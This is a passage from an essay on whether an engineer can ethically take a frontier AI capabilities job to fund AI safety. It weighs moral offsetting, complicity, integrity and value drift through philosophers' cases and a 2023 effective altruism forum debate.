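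John and colleagues reject the idea that restoring everyone's chances is enough. They describe Carolina, a mercenary whose unit is shooting at a crowd of civilians. She fires several rounds high into the air, so that they will come down on the crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she feels guilty and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She doesn't know who will put it on, and from her point of view it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it, but she has still plainly done wrong.

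But Carolina is trying to kill people. A driver might instead make a pointless trip through a village, adding 2 in a billion to each resident's chance of dying, and then pay to straighten a dangerous bend, which removes 5 in a billion. Few people would think he had done anything terrible, even though he could have paid for the bend and stayed at home. John and colleagues argue that any principled view that condemns Carolina must also condemn ordinary carbon offsets, because the causal structure is the same. But cases with the same causal structure can involve different intentions, and the engineer's intentions are closer to the driver's than to Carolina's.

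### What could leave everyone worse off

If the donations have only a 30% chance of working, they lower each person's risk of death by 1.5 in a billion on average instead of 5. Everyone's risk is then 0.5 in a billion higher overall, which means four more deaths on average. With these numbers, the donations need at least a 40% chance of working to offset, on average, the risk she adds.

| Situation | Job adds (per billion) | Donations remove (per billion) | Each person's risk |
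|---|---|---|---|
| Donations work as hoped | 2 | 5 | Falls by 3 |
| 30% chance that they work | 2 | 1.5 | Rises by 0.5 |
| 30% chance that they come too late | 2 | 3.5 | Falls by 1.5 |
| Other donors would have given half the money | 2 | 2.5 | Falls by 0.5 |
| She buys malaria nets instead | 2 | 0 | Rises by 2 |
| She works at the trading firm and gives $350,000 | 0 | 3.9 | Falls by 3.9 |

She can't fix this by sincerely believing the probability is 90% if the evidence supports 30%. According to Barry and Cullity, whether someone is reckless depends on the probability supported by the evidence she could reasonably be expected to know about. A man who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if he feels sure that he will miss.

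There is little evidence on how much someone would have to give to offset the harm done by such a job. Neil Levy, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral Offsetting* (2015), pointed out that this amount is hard to work out for a moral wrong, whereas carbon is readily measurable. One tonne of carbon dioxide in the air is much like another, but AI risk has no common unit for measuring how much a training run or a research grant changes it. A grant may also pay for work that makes AI more capable, as some safety research does, and so add to the risk the donor meant to reduce.

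The harm is just as uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that her work adds 0.1 in a billion to the risk and a 10% chance that it adds 19.1 in a billion, perhaps because she might hit on an important idea. The average is 2 in a billion. If she gave enough to offset the most likely outcome, she would offset only a twentieth of the average risk she imposes.

#### Late gifts and harms that nobody can undo

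A delay in offsetting carbon emissions matters little. Barry and Cullity cite Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. That figure assumes the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. They calculate that if someone's offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is about four hours of lost life. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, still counts the delay as one way offsetting can increase risk.

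Donations meant to offset AI risk may have a deadline, because a gift that arrives after the dangerous period offsets nothing, however large it is. An engineer at a frontier AI company often gets much of her pay in shares that the company releases over several years (vesting), so her work can contribute to the next model long before she has much to give. The research she funds then takes more years. If she burned out and left before her shares vested, she would already have sped up AI and would have little money to make up for it.

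She also couldn't correct a mistake. A passenger who learns that her trees burned down can plant more, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive compensation or to try a better research programme. Even a smaller step can be permanent, since a company can't take back a training method once its competitors have learned it. This is a reason to give early, from savings if she has any, and to give much more than seems enough.

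#### Gifts that change nothing

If a large foundation would have paid for the same project, the engineer's donation only frees the foundation to spend elsewhere, which may still do some good. But if half her money replaces funding that safety research would have received anyway, her donations remove 2.5 in a billion instead of 5. Anyone who uses replaceability to discount the harm from her job has to discount the good from her donations in the same way. If the donations also have only a 30% chance of working, they remove 0.75 in a billion, and everyone is worse off by 1.25 in a billion.

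#### What the people at risk would choose

If people object that they never consented to the risk, the engineer can reply, as MacAskill does on Sophie's behalf, that the job and the donations together are in their interest. But whether the teacher in Osaka would choose the AI job depends on what else the engineer could do. If the effect of donations is proportional to their size, giving $350,000 a year from the trading job would lower her risk by 3.9 in a billion without adding any. The AI job and its donations together lower it by 3 in a billion, so she would choose the trading job, as would everyone else if AI risk were all they cared about. On these numbers, they would choose the AI job only if no harmless job let the engineer give more than $270,000 a year.

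### Paying someone else not to pollute

Barry and Cullity reject some offsets that restore people's chances. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* explains their view with a boat trip that releases 100 units of toxin and causes one cancer death downstream on average. If the boater extracts 100 units, the trip is fine. But suppose he instead pays his neighbour Ned, who was about to go boating, to stay at home, and then goes himself. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, yet Barry and Cullity think this is wrong. In their view, the right comparison is with a river that neither boater has polluted, so stopping someone else's wrong doesn't count as an offset.

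This matters for both the engineer's donations and her argument that she is replaceable. Some AI safety donations pay for campaigns or laws to slow other companies down, which resembles paying Ned. Technical research is closer to the extractor, because it makes AI less dangerous whoever builds it. Her replaceability argument also resembles Ned's case, because by taking the job she keeps the next candidate out of it. If she gets no credit for displacing that candidate, she is responsible for all 90 minutes a year by which she speeds up AI, instead of 50, and the job adds 3.6 in a billion instead of 2. Her donations still offset that if they work as hoped, but by a much smaller margin.

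Berkey thinks the rule is too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units, each outing adds 100, extracting 100 units costs $100, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the boater goes out and spends $100 on extraction, Ned goes out too and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If the boater instead spends $50 on Ned and $50 on extraction, it ends up with 1,050. The second plan costs him the same and is better for everyone downstream, but Barry and Cullity's view permits only the first.

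Berkey would allow the second plan only if the boater spends at least as much as it would cost to extract everything he released. He should use that money to reduce the risk as much as he can. If he spent less, he would save money because Ned was planning to do wrong, and Berkey thinks other people's wrongdoing shouldn't make it cheaper to put people at risk.

Berkey argues that if it is wrong to emit carbon for pleasure without offsetting it, people should pay what carbon offsets would cost if everyone bought them, which is far more than the current price. Offsets are cheap now partly because so few people buy them. A University of Reading research blog gives the example of replacing inefficient stoves in poor countries, which saves a lot of carbon for little money, but only while there are inefficient stoves left to replace.

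One commenter on a 2024 forum post, *Cancelling GPT subscription*, noted that AI safety gets much less money than AI capabilities, and suggested that a donation would therefore probably more than offset the harm of paying OpenAI for ChatGPT. The commenter may be right about the effects. But on Berkey's view, this funding gap is a reason to give more than the offset seems to cost, since safety may be cheap to improve only because the people who profit from AI pay so little towards it.

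Some ChatGPT subscribers donate as much as they spend on the subscription. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* describes a plan to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and give $240 each to GovAI, which studies AI policy, and MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The engineer's company presumably hired her because her work is worth more to it than her $600,000 salary, so matching her contribution dollar for dollar would take more than she earns.

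### Whether every wrong has a price

If a large enough gift can cancel the wrongness of a small harm, could an even larger gift cancel the wrongness of a murder? John and colleagues imagine Marvin, who enjoys arson and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then pays for fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least as many similar deaths, but almost nobody would think this makes the arson permissible.

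They turn the worry into a proof:

1. Suppose a gift to other people can make at least one wrong act permissible.
2. Line up wrong acts from that one to the worst imaginable, each only slightly worse than the one before.
3. If some gift can make one act permissible, it would be arbitrary to say that no gift, however large, could do the same for the next.
4. By repeating that step, one reaches mass murder.

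One could avoid the conclusion by claiming that murder and similar acts are far worse than everything below them, which leaves a gap in the line. John and colleagues reply that acts with a steadily rising chance of killing someone fill the gap between a harmless act and a murder. They conclude that the first premise is false and that no gift of this kind, including carbon offsets, ever succeeds.

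The engineer's job fits uncomfortably well into that line, since it has a tiny chance of killing each person on Earth.

She has an answer that Marvin lacks. If an offset must leave each person at least as safe as before, it can only remove risk that the person already faced. If a man has a 1% chance of dying this year and someone's act adds another 50%, removing the original 1% can't bring his risk back down to 1%. And a murderer who saves five strangers has done nothing for his victim. So the line has a non-arbitrary stopping point, where there is no more risk to remove.

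Carolina could offset her bullets only because her colleagues were also shooting. Similarly, the more dangerous other people have made AI, the more risk the engineer's donations could remove, and so the more harm she could offset. This answer would therefore permit her to do more harm because other companies were reckless. That seems wrong, and it is close to what bothers Berkey about Ned.

Others draw the line by the kind of act. In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, Scott Alexander agrees with an earlier argument of Askell's that people can offset carbon emissions but "not city-nuking". (Askell's later paper with John and Wilkinson rejects carbon offsets too.) Askell had observed that the usual arguments against offsetting serious wrongs depend on how the world happens to be, and thought this should trouble people whose ethics is based on harm. Alexander wanted a reason that didn't depend on such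 facts, so he distinguishes axiology, which is about how good or bad the world is, from morality, which is about the rules people must follow. Emissions make the world slightly worse, which an offset can repair, but a murder breaks a rule, and doing good elsewhere doesn't change this.

On that view, whether the engineer can offset her work depends on whether capabilities work violates a side constraint or only makes the world more dangerous. People who already think it violates one will consider her donations irrelevant, and people who don't may not think she needs to justify the work.

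### If she should give the money anyway

Effective altruists often object to offsetting on the grounds that people who have a budget for doing good should spend all of it where it does the most good, regardless of what harm they have done (*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*). In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson calculates that offsetting one person's lifetime emissions adds at most seven years of life in total, while the same money would save at least one child, on average, if given to a malaria charity.

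One reply is that people owe something special to those they put at risk. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that people can have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity, even if offsetting meets only some of these duties. Barry and Cullity add that someone who imposes a serious risk for fun, and could remove it, can't justify leaving it in place by saying that she spent the money on helping others. But they concede that she could also have had fun in a less harmful way and given the money to a better cause. The engineer's equivalent is to work at the trading firm instead.

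Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* takes a middle position. He thinks people have distinctive reasons to right their own wrongs, but that doing much more good elsewhere can sometimes outweigh those reasons, especially when the people they wronged are unfairly well off. An AI catastrophe would threaten rich and poor alike, so his view gives the engineer only a limited reason to prefer malaria nets.

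If she thinks AI safety is the best cause, the same donation can be both the best gift and the best offset. But she then faces a more serious form of the objection. If she ought to give the money whether or not she does any harm, it is hard to see how giving it can also offset the harm. In Barry and Cullity's example, the people downstream have already hired a boater to extract 100 units of toxin. He does so, then releases 100 units of his own. He can't count the extraction as an offset, because he owed it to them anyway.

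How much this affects the engineer depends on how much she thinks she has a duty to give. If everyone should give away a tenth of their pay, only $390,000 of her $450,000 gift counts toward offsetting, because she already owed the other $60,000. If she believes she must give away everything she doesn't need, she has nothing left to offset with. *Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett, 2019) defines a moral indulgence so that the good act must go beyond duty and do more good than the bad act does harm.

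Less demanding moral views allow a person more choices. A 2022 paper at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* assumed that nobody has to help as much as possible or cause as little harm as possible. It argued that a person's other actions can sometimes make it permissible for her to cause certain kinds of harm.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge the engineer by what she would do (actualism) or by what she could do (possibilism). Suppose she could take the trading job and give $350,000, but knows that without the guilt of working on AI, she would keep the money. Foerster explains that under actualism, the AI job with donations could then be permissible, since she would otherwise take a harmless job and not donate. Under possibilism, it is still wrong, because she could do better. Some philosophers reject actualism because it lets people excuse a harm by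 pointing to their own unwillingness to do good without it.

Her motives also affect how much blame she deserves. Foerster uses a theory on which people deserve praise for a good act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it good. On this theory, she deserves no praise if she gives only to keep her own moral record clean, but some if she gives partly because she cares about the people she endangers. In that case, the praise she deserves for a very large gift could outweigh the blame for the job, even if the job is still wrong.

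Foerster ends by proposing moral triaging, an alternative that doesn't require anyone to believe in offsetting. Most people will do only so much for moral reasons, so they may achieve more by starting with whatever does the most good for the least effort. Jeff might decide to donate first and give up meat later, if at all, without claiming that the donation makes eating meat all right. An engineer who can't bring herself to leave an AI company could likewise give away most of her salary while admitting that she ought to leave.

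## Complicity and integrity

Even if the engineer's donations leave everyone safer, some people would say that she has taken part in something wrong by working at the AI company, and others would say that she has betrayed her own values.

The objection that a worker is complicit in other people's wrongs is separate from the objection that she compromises her own integrity. Someone who works for a reckless company may be complicit in its recklessness without betraying any commitment of her own. Someone who wrongly believes that a careful company is reckless may betray her commitments by working there, although there is no wrong for her to be complicit in.

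### Complicity without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, thinks people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". This is the central principle of his book *Complicity*, as quoted by Pauer-Studer (2018) in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. To take part, a person must intend to do her share of something a group does together. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", though neither arranged it alone. In the same way, a member of a gang can be accountable for what the gang did, even if the others would have done it without him.

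Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, uses a New Zealand court case to argue that someone can be an accomplice without affecting the crime. A man called Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he decided to stand outside the store and warn them if the police came, but he never told them. Someone else shouted the warning, and the court found that Larkin had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and his presence changed nothing. The law forbids standing watch because it tends to help burglars, but Kutz doesn't think it has to help in a particular case for the lookout to be an accomplice.

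Another legal philosopher, John Gardner, disagrees. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that accomplices always make a difference, though they make it through what other people do. His main example is an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The total number of arms deals might stay the same if he quit. But Gardner says that the dealer has added his own deals and prevented those his competitors would have made, and that he can't treat these as cancelling out. He has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He could cite the deals he prevented as a justification only if he had become an arms dealer to prevent them, which he clearly didn't.

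Kutz replies that this isn't a causal difference. Giving a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also replaces one crime with a slightly different one, but the shirt has no bearing on the killing.

If capabilities work is wrong, neither philosopher would accept as an excuse that the company could easily replace our engineer. But Gardner leaves room for her to justify what she does, as long as she cites reasons she acted on. She took the job so that she could donate, so she can cite her donations but not the worse engineer she may have kept out of the job. She might reply that she would have refused the job if nobody else had been willing to do it, so the replacement did matter to her decision. Gardner's rule seems too strict if it ignores that. Still, many people who say "someone else would do it anyway" only think of it after they have accepted the offer, so they can't give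 this reply.

Gardner's view also partly supports earning to give. He thinks that, other things being equal, people have as much reason to prevent other people's wrongs as to avoid committing their own, so a person can become an accomplice by failing to prevent a wrong. If our engineer could fund work that restrains a reckless company but takes a job that leaves her nothing to donate, she might be complicit in what that company does. Gardner adds that other things are rarely equal, because people are usually much better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's.

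### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. Their summary *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that affects the wrong or could affect it. People who commit a wrong together do something worse than complicity, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who only pardons a wrong that is entirely in the past may do something less bad than complicity, because she can no longer affect the wrong.

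In the book itself, Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, say how much blame an accomplice deserves, other things being equal:

blame = a function of (how bad the wrong is, responsibility for contributing, size of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

An accomplice is responsible, and can be blamed for complicity, only if she acts voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. If she meets these conditions, she deserves some blame even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose, and more if she does.

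The size of the contribution depends on several features, including centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of possible routes to the wrong that require the contribution, weighted by probability. Suppose a company will train a dangerous model in one of three ways: with a method our engineer is working on (20% likely), with a colleague's method (50%), or by using many more chips (30%). If nobody else could get her method to work, her centrality is 0.2. If there is a 90% chance that someone else could, it is only 0.02.

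Proximity also matters, so a contribution counts for less if many other choices and chance events must follow before the wrong occurs. It counts for more if nobody can reverse it, as when a researcher publishes a training method, or if the contributor helped plan the wrong. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. They consider both complicit, despite the great difference in their roles.

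They judge all this by what people could reasonably have expected at the time. A back-up assassin makes a potentially essential contribution even if his partner's first shot is fatal, because the partner's gun might have jammed. An engineer with an eager replacement is in a similar position, because the replacement might have failed or dropped out.

Lepora and Goodin argue that someone whose act is part of a wrong cannot escape responsibility by pointing out how many others joined in, even though each person's contribution can seem negligible in a large group. Hundreds of planes took part in the firebombing of Dresden, which killed 35,000 people by their book's figure. Any one pilot could say that the city would have burned without him, but they answer that the pilots' actions together were the firebombing.

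### Five workers

We assume for now that it is wrong for a frontier AI company to build ever more powerful models, because doing so endangers everyone. How much five workers share in that wrong depends on which account of complicity is right.

| Worker | Has she joined the company's project? | How much does she contribute to the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Yes, at its centre | A lot, and directly |
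| Product engineer | Yes | Some, through revenue |
| Safety researcher at the same company | Apparently yes | Perhaps nothing, or she may reduce it |
| Chip designer | Only as a supplier | Possibly a lot, but indirectly |
| Trader whose firm holds AI shares | Hardly | Close to nothing |

The middle column applies Kutz's test and the right-hand column follows Lepora and Goodin.

The pretraining researcher works on the main training run, as our engineer would. If the wrong is training the model, she is one of the people who commit it, like a pilot who bombed Dresden, and "complicit" is too weak a word. If the wrong is the executives' decision to go ahead without enough testing, she is their accomplice. In that case, being easy to replace would make her contribution less central to the wrong, but no less close to it.

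The product engineer's case is closest to one of Kutz's examples, which Pauer-Studer describes. An engineer at a large company designs control modules and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz holds that his constant dealings with it are enough to make him complicit. Someone who builds a chatbot's payment system is just as much a part of her company. On Lepora and Goodin's account, her contribution is fairly remote because it depends on customers paying, executives spending the money on training, and researchers making the training work.

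The safety researcher resembles Miriam, from another of Kutz's examples. Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department, on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project. A company may likewise pay for safety research because it can't sell models that misbehave. But unlike Miriam, whose research makes weapons better, the safety researcher may make the company's models less dangerous. That difference can count directly in Lepora and Goodin's account. Their account also gives the safety researcher a reason to look closely at her tasks, since making a model more obedient may mostly make it a better product.

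The chip designer may have no joint project with the AI company beyond a sale. He comes closer to joining one if he designs a chip to that company's specification for its next training run. On Lepora and Goodin's account, he could be quite blameworthy in either case. If chips are the bottleneck in AI progress, most ways of building a dangerous model may require his work, though many other people's decisions come between his design and that model.

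If the trader's firm bought existing shares on a stock exchange, it gave the AI company almost nothing, so she shares in hardly any contribution. She might still profit from a wrong. Gardner mentions multinational companies that benefit from cheap infrastructure built with slave labour, and says this is arguably a wrong that compounds the original one. He accepts that people sometimes call it complicity, but sets it aside because it doesn't help cause the original wrong. The trader could answer much of the complaint about profiting by giving away her part of the profit. That answer would be weaker if her firm had put new money into an AI company's funding round.

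The two accounts disagree most about the safety researcher and the chip designer. The safety researcher is more deeply involved by Kutz's test, because she belongs to the company and the chip designer only supplies it. Lepora and Goodin's account can easily give the opposite ranking, which seems more plausible, because it would be odd to blame someone more for making a dangerous project safer than for making it possible.

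They also differ over a pretraining researcher who is easy to replace. Kutz's principle makes her as accountable as a brilliant colleague whom nobody could replace. Lepora and Goodin would blame her less than that colleague, unless she counts as one of the people who commit the wrong. People who think replaceability matters a lot should therefore prefer Lepora and Goodin's account, but it still assigns her some blame.

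### Taking part in order to donate

Our engineer might say that her real project is funding AI safety, and that she works at the company only for the money. On Lepora and Goodin's account, not sharing the company's purpose could reduce her blame but doesn't remove it, because knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for some blame. The scientist who works on the bomb purely for pay doesn't share its planners' purpose either, and presumably he would still be complicit if he gave his pay to a peace charity.

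Being paid in shares weakens her defence further. The more the company is worth, the more she can donate, so she has a reason to hope it succeeds. She may want that only as a means to donating more, but she and the executives still want the same models to work and the same customers to buy them.

Kutz could add that an employee who intends to do her part in a training run participates in it, whatever she plans to do with her salary. Pauer-Studer thinks this view depends too much on psychology, because some people are very good at deceiving themselves about what they intend. She would rather ask whether a worker's description of her role makes sense, given the rules and standards of the organisation she works for. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but not if he rejects the rules altogether. The company will judge the engineer by how much she improves its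 models, and she has to accept that standard to keep her job. "Safety donor" accurately describes what she does with her money, but it can't replace "capabilities engineer" as a description of her work.

So the plan to donate doesn't change what she takes part in, though it might justify taking part. Lepora and Goodin (2015) allow that complicity, though still wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Aid workers who make deals with militias to reach refugees may have no other way to help them, but our engineer has another way to do good, at least while she can give $350,000 a year from the trading firm.

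### When people disagree about the danger

Complicity requires a wrong, and many people at frontier AI companies deny that they are doing anything wrong. They may think that the danger is small, or that a careful company reduces it by staying ahead.

The company can do wrong without causing a catastrophe. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, because he put people at risk without a good enough reason. The dispute is therefore about whether the risk is reasonable given the evidence, which people can argue about now.

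If executives sincerely and reasonably believe that a model is safe, that might excuse them, but it wouldn't automatically excuse an employee who knows better. Lepora and Goodin tie an accomplice's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how much blame the main wrongdoer deserves. In one of their examples, a man kills a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife. The threat excuses the killer, but the person who made it is fully to blame. Similarly, a chief executive's ignorance of good evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't excuse an engineer who has that evidence.

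She may only suspect that the work is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is taking an unjustifiable risk. Perhaps nobody could know for certain. But a driver who takes a stranger to a bank, thinking there is a 30% chance that he means to rob it, can't defend herself afterwards by saying that she wasn't sure. The driver should have found out more or refused to take him. The more serious the possible wrong, the less likely it has to be before someone should hesitate.

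This makes complicity a more serious charge against people who worry about AI than against colleagues who don't. An engineer who has looked into the danger and honestly concluded that it is negligible may not meet the knowledge condition. Someone who takes the job to fund AI safety almost certainly does, since her plan only makes sense if she thinks the danger is real.

If she is mistaken and the company's work is fine, she isn't complicit in anything, but she still spends her working life on something she believes to be wrong.

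### George and the chemical weapons

Bernard Williams, who also invented the case of Jim and the captives, described a man with a similar problem. George, who deeply opposes chemical weapons, can take a job at a factory that makes them. If he turns it down, a rival will take it and develop the weapons with far more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should apparently accept. Williams argued that George has a strong moral reason to refuse, because the work is so contrary to his commitments.

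MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, and that the same objection seems to apply to a climate campaigner who works for a petrochemical company to fund climate projects. He sets aside the practical worry that she would burn out, since that is about how the job affects her, not whether she should want it. But he argues that the objection often fails for people who earn to give, for one of two reasons.

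Some people considering earning to give may have no commitment against the job. Many people have nothing against finance, for example, and a campaigner who couldn't bear to work for an oil company might not mind management consultancy. Others are young and haven't formed deep moral commitments yet, so they are still deciding what sort of person to be when they choose a career.

His other reply is that the commitment may rest on a mistake. The campaigner dislikes petrochemical companies because people who work for them usually harm the climate. If working for one while funding climate projects would reduce the harm, her dislike conflicts with the commitment to protecting the climate that it came from. In that case, MacAskill says, integrity requires her to give up the dislike.

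The reply about lacking a commitment doesn't help our engineer, who already believes that capabilities work endangers everyone. If anything, it favours the trading firm for her, just as it favours consultancy for the campaigner. It does apply to some of her colleagues. In a 2023 forum comment, Søren Elverlin described meeting an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. When Elverlin asked about AI safety, the developer didn't seem to have thought about it much. Such a person may not violate his own integrity by doing the work, but he deserves little credit for that.

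It also isn't clear how much having no fixed commitments should reassure young people. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry, because both choices help determine who a person becomes. He uses this to argue that people needn't pick whichever career does the most good. But the comparison also gives a graduate with no settled views about capabilities work a reason to ask whether she wants to become someone who does it. Cholbi also distinguishes careers from jobs. He says biological research is a perfectly good career, but a job developing deadlier microbes for warfare is wrong. A machine learning engineer can likewise reject one job without giving up her profession.

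MacAskill's reply about mistaken commitments is more promising, but it depends on what our engineer is committed to. If she is committed only to making a catastrophe less likely, then her opposition to capabilities work is a means to that end, and she should drop it if the AI job plus donations would lower the risk more than anything else she could do. Integrity then gives her no reason for or against the job beyond how much good it does. She would also have to be fairly sure that the job would lower the risk most. By the earlier calculation, the AI job beats the trading job only if a year's delay is worth less than about $1.1 billion, and nobody can show her that it is, so it would be premature to tell her she has made a mistake.

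She may instead be committed to not helping to endanger people. She didn't derive this commitment from some other aim, so showing her that the job would serve another aim doesn't show that she is mistaken.

MacAskill needs to allow for commitments of this kind, because otherwise his reply would also defeat George's objection. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because they kill people horribly. Taking the job would slow their development, so one could tell him that his reluctance conflicts with the concern behind it. If Williams is right about George, as MacAskill grants, then George must object to making the weapons himself, however many weapons there will be. Our engineer can have the same objection to building powerful AI.

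### Engels

MacAskill's counterexample is Friedrich Engels, who was committed to communism but worked for a capitalist firm. Engels hated the job and used his earnings to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing to work for such a firm. MacAskill says anyone who objects to earning to give on grounds of integrity has to explain why Engels acted so well.

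Engels's example shows that people can keep their integrity in jobs they find repellent. It also counts against the view that integrity is mainly about avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing. Gardner notes that some philosophers call it self-indulgent or squeamish to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. Engels seems to have cared more about his cause than about how his job looked.

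But the firm hardly affected the prospects of communism, with or without Engels, and defeating his cause was not its main business. A closer comparison to our engineer would be an Engels who joined a secret police force, helped it find communists, and sent his salary to Marx. He might still have done his cause more good than harm, but most communists would understandably have doubted his integrity. The real Engels is more like someone who dislikes finance but takes the job at the trading firm to fund AI safety.

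Our engineer could reply that one person's work also speeds up AI very little, perhaps by 50 minutes a year. That is a fair point about the size of the harm, but it doesn't answer the objection about integrity, because the secret policeman could say the same if he caught only one communist a year.

### Whether to criticise people who take these jobs

In March 2023 members of the effective altruism community argued about how to treat people who work at AI companies. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee🔹 (2023) described overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation that also advances capabilities. The post accepted criticism of organisations, but asked people not to scrutinise an individual's choice of job unless that person wanted feedback. It argued that outsiders usually don't know someone's reasons,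 and that nobody knows which strategy for making AI safe will work.

The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that no career seemed to him as harmful as working directly on cutting-edge capabilities. People who do it without a very good reason, or some other major contribution, should not remain members of the community in good standing. He mentioned earning to give through such work in passing, and called it "even more reprehensible than SBF stealing money from FTX customers" and donating it. (SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried.)

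A commenter, Sanjay, objected that this was a very strong claim. He said that capabilities work might turn out to be good on balance, and that he was surprised to see the word "reprehensible" given so much uncertainty.

Habryka then qualified his comments. He still thought that causing human extinction would be vastly worse than fraud, and that founding a company like OpenAI was worse than what Bankman-Fried did. But he accepted that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried, because each adds so little to the risk. He also said that fraud crosses clearer lines, so although both deserve a strong response, most people shouldn't react to someone who does capabilities work for money as they would to a fraudster.

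His point about the average researcher depends on how much harm speeding up AI does. If a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, then the 50 minutes a year by which our engineer speeds up AI would cause about 7,600 deaths on average. Leaving aside her donations, most people would consider that much worse than a theft, even one of billions of dollars. Anyone who accepts such an estimate has to rely on Habryka's other point, that fraud breaks a clear and widely accepted rule while capabilities work does not. Someone whose estimate is a thousand times lower can agree with him on both points.

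Sanjay's appeal to uncertainty didn't persuade Habryka, who said few people who had thought hard about the risk still wanted AI to arrive sooner. He added that an activity can be criticized even if some sane people support it, since intelligent people also supported the rise of the Soviet Union. The appeal is probably weaker now that Amodei and Altman have themselves called for slower progress.

Eevee🔹 also asked readers to be kind to everyone trying in good faith to reduce the risk. A commenter called levin pointed out that people judge others' good faith largely by their actions, and that a useful test is to tell someone politely that her work seems harmful and see how she responds. He thought it could have been incredibly valuable if more people had confronted FTX staff with their suspicions. An engineer with a considered plan to donate should be able to pass that test, and she might even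 welcome it as a check on a decision she could easily have talked herself into.

A commenter called Larks defended people who take these jobs. He expected AI to go well only if the people building it came to worry about safety, so he thought it was often good for effective altruists to work at AI companies. He preferred to call this a disagreement about strategy rather than selling out. But he rejected the idea that critics should wait to be invited, arguing that nobody needs permission to tell a friend not to drive drunk.

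This defence covers our engineer only if she speaks up at work. If she keeps quiet to protect the salary she wants to give away, her colleagues get little benefit from her concern, and the company has gained one more capable engineer.

Eevee🔹 later explained that the post was about people who work on safety at these companies, and agreed that engineers with plenty of other options seem to act wrongly if they choose capabilities research. Habryka was only partly reassured, because he thought companies could easily attract altruists by calling a job "safety" when its main effect was to bring in money. He said he judged people more harshly if they worked on capabilities but described it as safety work.

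Much of the dispute was about what follows from deciding that someone's job is wrong. In *From philanthropy to philanthropists*, Parr distinguishes wrongdoing from blame to defend a demanding view of career choice. He thinks people who aren't willing to pursue careers that reduce injustice do wrong, but generally don't deserve blame for it. Someone could likewise tell our engineer frankly that she should resign, without treating her as a bad person.

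That would satisfy Eevee🔹's wish for kindness better than Habryka's wish for a deterrent. Habryka wanted people's standing to depend on their careers partly so that the community's valuable trust and institutions wouldn't benefit people who increase the risk. A community can withhold them from someone without blaming her, as a bank can refuse a loan to an honest person who is unlikely to repay it. But if it does so too readily, engineers who worry about AI may stop discussing their jobs with anyone who would argue with them.

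## How the job can change the worker's values

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that our engineer lives on $150,000 every year, gives away the rest and worries about AI as much as she did when she accepted the offer. Working at a frontier AI company could change that. She might stop donating, come to think the work is less dangerous, or decide that it is harmful and stay anyway.

A change in the worker's views counts as a value shift only if she would not have endorsed it beforehand. If she worries less because a colleague showed her a good argument she had never heard, she has learned something, but if it's because nobody at lunch seems worried, her values have shifted. Other people can mistake one for the other, and she may too.

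### When the donations stop

Our engineer could stop giving without changing her mind about anything, just by getting used to spending more. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports an estimate that 96% of Anthropic's employees held shares worth more than $1 million when the company went public in November 2026. The typical San Francisco home had sold for $1.7 million the month before. Many of her colleagues can afford one, but someone who lives on $150,000 can't easily do so. If half her salary goes to a mortgage, she can no longer give that half away.

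Suppose there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that she stops giving for good, and that she stays at the company for ten years either way. On average she gives $2.9 million instead of $4.5 million, but she still speeds up AI by 50 minutes each year. Her donations then outweigh the harm only if a year's delay is worth less than about $3.1 billion, compared with about $4.7 billion if she never stops giving.

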